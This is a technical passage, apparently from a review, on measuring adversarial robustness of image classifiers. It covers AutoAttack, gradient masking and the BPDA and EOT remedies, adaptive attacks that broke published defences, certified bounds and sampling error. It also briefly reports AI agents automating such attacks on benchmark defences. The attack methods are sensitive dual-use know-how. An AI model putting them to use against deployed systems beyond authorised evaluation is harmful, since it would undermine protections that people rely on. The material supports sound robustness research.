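### What a cheaper suite loses

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, measured what each stage of AutoAttack contributes. They ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255 against three adversarially trained models and one that masks its gradients the same way the Xiao model does. The table shows two of the adversarially trained models and the gradient-masking one. Each cell gives the robust accuracy after that stage and the average number of passes per image up to that point.

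| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | XCiT-L12 | Masked ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% (196) | 59.7% (195) | 35.7% (142) |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.8% (1,440) | 58.2% (1,262) | 24.4% (629) |
| + FAB | 67.8% (3,290) | 58.1% (2,848) | 24.4% (1,267) |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% (6,683) | 58.1% (5,755) | 13.5% (1,818) |

On the adversarially trained models, FAB and Square Attack account for more than three quarters of the passes but lower the score by at most 0.1 points. On the masked model, leaving out Square Attack would raise the score from 13.5% to 24.4%. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models and using the full suite when the evaluator suspects masking. This advice depends on the evaluator reliably suspecting masking when it is present, and some masked models show none of the usual signs.

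*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortens AutoAttack by leaving out FAB and testing only a quarter of the CIFAR images. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. The paper argues that this doesn't affect its comparisons because every model faces the same test, but that is true only if the shorter test overstates every model's robust accuracy by about the same amount. The study keeps Square Attack, which guards against the largest differences in this error.

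An evaluator with little computing power could run both Auto-PGD attacks on every image and then try Square Attack on 50 randomly chosen survivors. This takes at most 250,000 queries, whereas running Square Attack on all 678 survivors of the WideResNet takes about 3.4 million. On the masked model, Square Attack broke 109 of 244 survivors, so a sample of 50 would contain about 22 failures, enough to show that the full run was necessary. If Square Attack could break only 1% of the survivors, the sample would contain no failures about 60% of the time, but the resulting error in robust accuracy would be less than one point.

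## Designing attacks for the defence under test

A new defence can defeat every attack in a fixed suite. Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks with the defences of 2020 in mind, and researchers can now run the suite on a new defence before publishing it. They drop or revise the designs that AutoAttack breaks, so defences whose adversarial examples it misses are probably overrepresented among published ones.

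A defence by Alfarra and colleagues takes two gradient steps before classifying an image, to make the network more confident in the label it already predicts. This almost never changes the label, so it can't make the network more robust. But it makes the network nearly certain about every image, which leaves the loss almost flat. PGD then has no useful gradient, and the scores change too little to guide Square Attack. Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, used RayS, an attack that needs only the final label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defence.

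An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker should start once the defence is completely specified, and that only the threat model should limit the attacker. If the inventors then change the defence, the attacker gets to attack again. In this respect, a final adaptive attack is like a held-out test set, which loses its value if developers keep adjusting their model to it.

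### Broken gradients, randomness and inner loops

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that necessarily results from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds and give a way to overcome each.

Gradients are shattered if they don't exist or are wrong, often because the model contains a step such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classification. Both 0.54 and 0.541 become 0.5, so the derivative is zero and PGD doesn't change the value. Yet an attacker with a limit of 8/255 can raise 0.54 to 0.571, which rounds to 0.6, so a change of about 0.03 in the image changes the classifier's input by 0.1.

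The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, rounding included, but puts a smooth function in place of the rounding when computing the gradient. If the preprocessing step g returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. For a classifier f this gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

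In the example, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.5 and uses it to move 0.54. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations. But the forward pass has to remain exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute in both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack failed completely.

Gradients are stochastic if the model makes random choices at inference. A step that raises the loss under one draw may lower it under the next. Square Attack has a similar problem, because it may keep a useless change that coincided with a lucky draw. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging that exposed Parametric Noise Injection. It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

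∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Here t is the random transformation and E is the average over its possible values. The attacker estimates this average from several draws of t. The random error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as much computation.

Gradients vanish or explode when the model runs an optimisation loop on each input, for example to find the most natural-looking image nearby. Backpropagating through the loop multiplies roughly one factor per iteration. Over a hundred iterations, factors of 0.9 shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and factors of 1.1 enlarge it almost 14,000 times. One remedy is to find a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z instead of the input x. Since the classifier f satisfies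 f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), the attacker can compute gradients without backpropagating through the loop. BPDA can also avoid this backpropagation.

### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks by Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, always within the inventors' own threat model. The table shows the defences for which they give a claimed accuracy. The perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.031 in ℓ∞, except for cascade adversarial training, where it is 0.015.

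| Defence | Data | Kind of obfuscation | Claimed | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | Shattered, partly stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
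| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the inventors' own tests, a white-box attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples made for a different network left it with only 67%, a sign that the white-box attack was weak. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The inventors had trained their network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

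The inventors of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack that averages over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran it. To exclude successes due to chance, they counted an image as broken only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to zero.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with a similar image from a generator network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, and the classifier would get them all wrong. The real version searches imperfectly for a matching image and so alters them. The researchers therefore used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of the digits.

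### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from the main machine-learning conferences, chosen to cover a variety of strategies. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of a baseline model without the defence. They contacted the teams behind the defences, and all but one replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

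The successful attacks required no new technique. They were usually close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, and were simpler than the attacks the defences' inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what needed to change for their own. Tramèr and colleagues prefer simple attacks because it is easier to find out why one has failed.

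Several inventors of defences had tested them using a loss that didn't measure whether an attack succeeded. Suppose a defence has a classifier and a detector that rejects suspicious images, and the attacker maximises the sum of their losses. An image that scores 10 against the classifier and 0 against the detector then has a higher total than one that scores 3 against each, although only the second may fool both. A better optimiser wouldn't fix this, because it would still favour the first image. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. For many detectors, they recommend picking a natural image from another class and altering the input until an inner layer of the network responds as it does to that image.

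One of the thirteen was k-Winners Take All, the Xiao model in the earlier tables, which was designed to ruin gradients. When a loss was hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes found black-box attacks more effective than gradient-based ones, even though they had full access to the model. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding.

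### Models that optimise at test time

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences that run an iterative procedure on every input. Some purify the image before an ordinary network classifies it, and others adjust the network itself. The table shows seven of the nine on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, named after their first authors. The last column is the robust accuracy of the same network without the defence.

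| Defence | Time per image, relative to the network alone | Reported | Re-evaluated | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi 2020 | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Yoon 2021 | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Hwang 2021 | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Kang 2021 | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Mao 2021 | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Wu 2021 | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra 2022 | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

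The last column matters because most of these defences are added to a network that is already robust. With the Mao defence, the network scores 58.4%, which would be respectable for a new model, but without it the same network scores 59.4% and runs 407 times as fast.

The Kang and Mao evaluations overstated robustness because of how AutoAttack handles failed attacks. Both teams ran AutoAttack on the network without the defence, then tested the defended network on the images it returned. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so many of these "adversarial examples" were unmodified. The Kang defence had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack's output. When Croce and colleagues instead used the highest-loss images that Auto-PGD had found, including those that hadn't fooled the network without the defence, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

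One-step FGSM often beat PGD against the Shi defence, a familiar sign of gradient masking. The defence's purification loop produces a series of intermediate images. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all of them instead of using only the gradient at the last one, which reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

### Purification by diffusion models

DiffPure adds random noise to an image to drown out any adversarial perturbation, removes the noise in many steps with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. An attack has to handle the randomness and compute gradients through all the denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation through those steps needs more memory than most graphics processors have, so the original evaluation used the adjoint method, which needs less memory but gives gradients whose accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

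Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the loop with a few large denoising steps that remove the same total noise. This made direct backpropagation possible. They then compared attacks on DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | How it obtains the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Smooth substitute for the purifier | 81.45% |
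| PGD with averaging | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened loop | 63.60% |
| PGD with averaging | Shortened loop | 46.84% |

Better gradients account for the 28 points between the two PGD rows. Randomness probably explains much of AutoAttack's 17-point disadvantage against PGD on the same shortened loop. BPDA does worst, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes to its use of the identity function in place of the purifier. That substitution is fair for JPEG compression and blurring, which barely alter a clean image, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a different attack and got 46.88%, almost the same figure as Lee and Kim.

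That agreement did not mean the attacks had converged. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier code for exact gradients, such as rounding errors that made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. With corrected gradients and a larger classifier, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 17.19% when one wrong answer in ten purifications counted as a failure, and to 39.45% when the model took a majority vote over the ten.

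Some of the failures behind the 17.19% may be luck. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the one-in-ten rule to model an attacker who resubmits an image until it gets through. But the evaluators check ten purifications at every attack step, so an image can face 1,000 random draws over 100 steps. The majority-vote result is less sensitive to luck, although it applies to a modified defence.

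Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging gradients over all purifications misleads the attacker, who should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reran the attack based on this idea with correct gradients. Under majority voting, it beat the standard attack on DiffPure by 3 images out of 256 and did clearly worse on another purifier, GDMP. Under the one-in-ten rule, it did better on DiffPure (10.16% robust accuracy against 17.19%), a difference Kassis and colleagues attributed to random variation.

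Their largest correction concerns MimicDiffusion, whose paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. That figure should have aroused suspicion, because it is 17 points above the best defended model that Bunzel collected from RobustBench. MimicDiffusion generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original attack therefore lost the only path for gradients between the loss and the input. With that path restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote of 128 purifications, and to 2.73% when a single misclassification counted as a failure.

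*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these purifiers mainly use randomness to evade attacks and do little to remove the perturbation. If so, their scores should keep falling as attackers handle the randomness better. *TARO* (2026) reports that its new diffusion purifier largely withstands an attack by Kassis and colleagues that reduces the robust accuracy of standard purifiers to 0.0%. That attack uses a perceptual limit instead of an ℓ∞ one. The result needs to be confirmed by independent attacks on *TARO*'s purifier before anyone relies on it.

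*Keep It Real* tests purifiers that compress and reconstruct the image. One of them, the Hyperprior model, had withstood PGD by masking its gradients, and it lost its apparent robustness under adapted attacks. Models that reconstruct more realistic detail lost little accuracy under the same attacks. But at ε = 16/255, BPDA with a neural network as the substitute was sometimes more effective than PGD with the true gradients, which suggests that these models also mask their gradients to some extent.

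### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

One 2024 defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and classifies them using several layers of one network. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' answers by rescaling each layer's scores, so that no layer or class dominates, and then taking each class's third-highest score across the layers. The defence looked promising because it did well under AutoAttack without adversarial training. Unbounded attacks on it also produced images that people could recognise as the target class, which is common in robust models.

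Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two signs that the original attack was unreliable before they built a stronger one. They plotted the loss around an image and found that it was full of spikes, but became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checked whether the original attack could find it. The attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

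The researchers then improved the attack in stages. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples made with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
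| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax while making the adversarial examples strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. Gradient descent had trouble converging against the complete defence, but examples made against the simplified version transferred well to it. The final figures are uncertain by several points because they come from only 100 images, but that uncertainty is small compared with the drop of 50 points.

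The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total could reach ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, who co-invented the defence, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them against the original images with a separate program.

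### Automating the search

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), by Yao and colleagues, partly challenges this. Their tool, A³, breaks known adaptive attacks into reusable components and searches for the combination that works best on each defence. Of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten, and did about as well or better on the rest. Such a search can find the right loss or remove a troublesome layer, but it is limited to the components its designers included.

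AI agents are not limited to a fixed list of attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could attack published image-classifier defences using the original code. They found 211 suitable papers and got the code for 46 to run, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of clean accuracy.

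The agent worked in four stages, and most failures came early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a standard form, made 22 differentiable, completed a useful one-step attack on 13, and broke 11 with PGD. In one case, it tried to fix a missing gradient by returning the sum of the pixels, which is differentiable but useless. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

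The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones. Several agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively. These agents date from the first half of 2025, so the figures almost certainly understate current agents' abilities. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, but an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence works. Halving accuracy is also a demanding criterion for a break, since an attack that lowered the Alfarra defence's score from 79.2% to 66.6% would not count.

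### Comparable scores or tight ones

A fixed suite applies the same attacks to every model, takes a known amount of compute and lets anyone repeat the measurement. But its error can vary widely between models. AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy is within a few points of the best known figure for many adversarially trained networks, but it was 51 points too high for the defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere". Its scores are therefore comparable only between models for which its error is about the same. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, randomness or optimisation at inference to try to ensure this, but that leaves out whole families of defences.

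Adaptive attacks give tighter bounds, but the result depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Evaluators have reported robust accuracies from 81% down to 10% for DiffPure under the same ℓ∞ limit, depending on how they computed gradients and which rule they used for random models. A table of adaptive scores would therefore partly rank defences by how much attention they had received. Carlini, Rando and colleagues observe that researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as a publishable contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight to thirteen at a time. A defence that none of these papers covers keeps its original score.

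Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training and certified smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of an image, as the approaches that have held up, though both have serious drawbacks. A high AutoAttack score is therefore much more trustworthy for a new variant of adversarial training than for a purifier.

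Evaluators can use both methods, publishing the standard suite's score for comparison and the lowest score from any valid attack as the best estimate of robust accuracy. It also helps to report the score of the same network without the defence, describe the adaptive attacks that failed, and release the adversarial images so others can check them.

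## How far the score can be from the true value

A measured robust accuracy can be wrong for two unrelated reasons. The attacks may have missed adversarial examples, which always makes the score too high. The test images may also happen to be easier or harder than other images of the same kind, and this sampling error can push the score either way. Collecting more test images reduces only the sampling error.

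Suppose a model survives an attack on a share p of all the images that could have ended up in the test set. If the test set is a random sample of n of them, the measured share has a standard error, the typical size of its chance deviation from p, of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured share contains p about 95% of the time.

| Test images | 95% interval at 50% robust accuracy |
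|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points |

Evaluators can usually attack all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues score models on a fixed random sample of 5,000 images, because attacking all 50,000 would take too long.

This interval describes accuracy under one attack, which may be far above robust accuracy. With 10,000 images, PixelDefend's original score of 75% would have had an interval from 74.2% to 75.8%, yet a stronger attack reduced accuracy to less than 10%. Testing a million images would have narrowed the interval but kept it near 75%. The upper end of the interval is still informative because robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under any one attack, but the lower end doesn't limit how low robust accuracy might be.

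### Comparing two models image by image

Suppose model A classifies 500 of 1,000 images correctly under an attack and model B classifies 520 correctly. If each model had been tested on its own random sample, the 95% interval for the two-point difference would be ±4.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But evaluators normally test both models on the same images, and an image that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. If the sample contains many hard images, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little.

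Let a be the number of images that only A gets right under attack, and b the number that only B gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − a)/n, and its standard error is

√( (a + b)/n − ((b − a)/n)² ) / √n

The more often the models agree, the smaller this is. The table shows two ways in which A could score 50% and B 52%.

| Only A right | Only B right | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
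| 20 | 40 | 2 points | ±1.5 points |
| 140 | 160 | 2 points | ±3.4 points |

The first result is good evidence that B does better against this attack, and the second is not. A reader who has only the two scores can't tell which case applies. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for such comparisons. The test uses only the images on which the models disagree. Its statistic, (b − a)²/(a + b), exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time if the models are equally good. The statistic is 6.7 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

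*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which concerns tests of language models, calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" and recommends that researchers publish paired standard errors. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared models' answers on clean and altered versions of the same images and found that the gain varied. Pairing reduced the standard error of the change in accuracy by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for a much harsher alteration.

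Comparing models on the same images does not correct for failed attacks. Under cross-entropy Auto-PGD, the Wang and Zhang model is about 25 points more accurate than the Mądry model. With 10,000 images, that difference would be statistically significant under any test, but under the full AutoAttack suite the Wang and Zhang model is 17 points less accurate than the Mądry model.

### Certified accuracy, the bound from below

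A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model is robust on an image, which no attack can do. For an image x with correct label y, the quantity that matters is the smallest lead the correct label can have:

m(x) = min over permitted x′ and wrong labels i of ( z_y(x′) − z_i(x′) )

The model is robust on the image exactly when m(x) is positive. Any altered image an attack tries gives an upper bound on m(x). A verifier computes a lower bound on m(x) and certifies the image if that bound is positive. Certified accuracy is the share of test images the verifier certifies, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

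Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a simple way to compute such a number. It starts with the range of each colour value, from x − ε to x + ε, and works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take. It then uses those ranges to find the ranges in the next layer, and so on up to the logits. The result is valid but often very loose, because the method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. Suppose two units equal the same input value, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result of the subtraction is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

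Stronger verifiers use tighter approximations and split the problem into cases, such as whether a particular ReLU is on or off. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier can determine whether the model is robust on each image, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. In practice, the verifier stops at a time limit and counts undecided images as uncertified. A weak verifier therefore underestimates the model's robustness, which is the opposite of the error a weak attack causes.

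Certified training reduces this problem by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. Ordinary adversarial training does not optimize for tight bounds.

### How wide the bracket is

The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein report both for a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) that Huan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2020. At ε = 0.3, a verifier had certified 93.32% accuracy, and AutoAttack leaves 93.96%. The true value on this test set is therefore known to within 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 digits. The attack in the original paper had left 96.38%, so AutoAttack narrowed the range by about four fifths, from 3.06 points to 0.64. Square Attack alone achieved nearly all of this reduction, lowering accuracy to 93.97%, while the best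 gradient attack in the suite left 94.88%.

Sampling error is now about as large as the remaining uncertainty from the attacks. For new digits of the same kind, it widens the range to roughly 92.8–94.4%.

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is much harder to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. They gave the "teacher" ordinary adversarial training and trained the "student" to match the teacher's outputs while minimising a loss based on IBP. The table shows two students, one teacher and the digit classifier. All figures are percentages except the width, which is in percentage points.

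| Network | Data and ε | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Width of bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2020, certified training | MNIST, 0.3 | 98.38 | 93.96 | 93.32 | 0.64 |
| Student, certified training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 |
| Student, certified training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 |
| Teacher, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 | about 42 |

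At 8/255, the bracket is under one point wide for the student and about 42 points wide for its teacher, but the student's accuracy is almost 20 points lower than the teacher's on clean images and 5 points lower under AutoAttack. The teacher's certifiable share of "about 0" is a rough figure, because the researchers tried only the first ten images and the verifier settled none of them within 1,000 seconds each. Ten failures in ten tries are compatible with a share of up to about 26%, which would still leave the bracket 16 points wide.

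Nobody has proved that the teacher is more robust than the student, but it probably is, because stronger attacks have seldom lowered AutoAttack's scores for adversarially trained networks by much. Croce and colleagues leave certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, off their leaderboards because the upper bounds from attacks are usually much closer to the true value.

Sampling error remains even when the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are close. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested a certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network on 200 images at 2/255. Accuracy under PGD was 39.5%, and two verifiers each certified 39.5%, so the robust accuracy on those images is exactly 39.5%. The 95% confidence interval for robust accuracy on new images is ±6.8 points.

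The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced this network, whose design guarantees that no logit changes by more than the largest change to any input value. If the correct label's logit exceeds every other logit by more than 2ε, no permitted change can alter the prediction, so certification requires little more than comparing the logits. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks of this kind as the undisputed leaders at 8/255. The most robust model Bunzel collected from RobustBench scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so certified accuracy is still far below what seems achievable under attack.

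Even a proof of robustness can fail if its assumptions don't hold. Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to break certificates that would hold in exact arithmetic.

### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers struggle with large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network by building a new classifier around it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and return the label that the network gives most often. If the network gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, the smoothed answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

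R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25, a network must label at least 97.7% of noisy copies correctly to certify an image at the common limit of ε = 0.5. The formula uses only p to describe the network, so it must hold even for the least robust network with that p, and a particular network may be robust well beyond R.

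Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculate a value that p exceeds with high confidence. The chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% for each image. Over 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most ten, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy. For this reason they call the result "approximate" certified accuracy, and they show how to convert it into a high-probability bound on the certified accuracy of the whole test set. The number of samples also limits the radius. At σ = 0.25, even if all 100,000 copies are classified correctly, the certified radius is only about 0.95.

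*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022) points out that the smoothed classifier is deterministic in theory, because p is fixed for each image. In practice, the classifier votes over a finite number of noisy copies, so its answer can occasionally differ from the one the certificate covers.

### Variation across random seeds

AutoAttack makes random choices, such as its starting points and the positions of Square Attack's patches. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation was never more than 0.018 points. One CIFAR-10 model averaged 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or fewer than two images in 10,000. Their leaderboard lists the same model at 62.76%, because it uses the lowest score from any known evaluation. Other attacks therefore lowered the score by 0.06 points, nearly four times the standard deviation. Repeating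 an attack shows only how consistent its score is, because the attack can miss the same adversarial examples every time.

Retraining a network from a different seed changes the score more. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) ran adversarial training five times on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation of 0.182 points under 100-step PGD. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, three runs of TRADES ranged from 49.79% to 50.31%.

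Training variation matters for claims that one training method is better than another, which often rest on one run of each. It doesn't matter to someone choosing between two finished networks, because each has a fixed robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues' student has 0.32 points more certified accuracy at 8/255 than the best earlier ReLU network. But in another comparison they report 35.60% for their method with the same settings, 0.24 points below their main figure. A lead of 0.32 points from single runs is therefore weak evidence that their method is better.

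### What a score means for a randomised model

For a model that makes random choices, "correct under every permitted change" is no longer simply true or false for an image. Suppose that, under the most harmful perturbation, a model still labels an image correctly 60% of the time. The image could contribute to robust accuracy in several ways:

- 0.6, if the score is the expected accuracy on one attempt
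- 1, if the model takes a majority vote over very many runs
- about 0.006, if the model has to be right ten times in a row

These are all reasonable measures of different systems or attackers, but they aren't comparable. Croce and colleagues give this ambiguity as one reason for excluding randomised models from RobustBench.

Croce and Hein use expected accuracy. They report 26.3% for one defence, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points over five runs. This standard deviation covers only the model's own randomness. They tested the defence on 1,000 images because it was slow, so sampling error adds a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points.

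### Auditing with training-time canaries

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller plant mislabelled images in the training data to find the weak inputs that an average over the test set hides. The term "canary" comes from privacy audits, in which auditors insert unusual records into training data to see whether a model leaks them.

The auditor first trains a reference model on the normal data. For each training image, the auditor takes the lead m of the correct label over the runner-up and estimates how small an attack could make it:

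score = m − ε Σⱼ |∂m/∂xⱼ|

FGSM uses the same linear approximation. The auditor selects the 1% of images with the lowest scores (500 on CIFAR-10), changes their labels to the runner-up class, and trains the defended model on the altered data. The trained model will assign the false label to some of these relabeled images, called canaries. The auditor attacks those canaries with 20-step PGD, trying to restore the true label, and records the share of attacks that succeed within 8/255 and the smallest ε at which each one succeeds.

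| Defence | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate on test images | Canaries that learned the false label | Of these, share returned to the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

MART is a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images. The three defences differ by up to 3 points in robust accuracy but by up to 27 points in the last column. For Mądry adversarial training, 61% of the learned canaries had already returned to their true label at 4/255.

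Comparing 36.82% with 91.10% is misleading, although Jung and Szyller interpret the gap as evidence of failures that standard evaluation misses. The attack on test images turns right answers into wrong ones. The attack on canaries does the reverse, which is easier because the rest of the training data teaches the network to recognise the canaries correctly.

The paper's control experiment supports this objection. The researchers matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and a similar score, but did not change the ordinary image's label. The model still gave 119 of these 500 images the runner-up label, and the attack returned 118 of the 119 (99.16%) to the correct label, at a smaller average ε than for the canaries. Planting false labels therefore made such mistakes more common but no easier to reverse. Robust accuracy already counts images that the model gets wrong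 without an attack as failures, so these reversals reveal no new failures.

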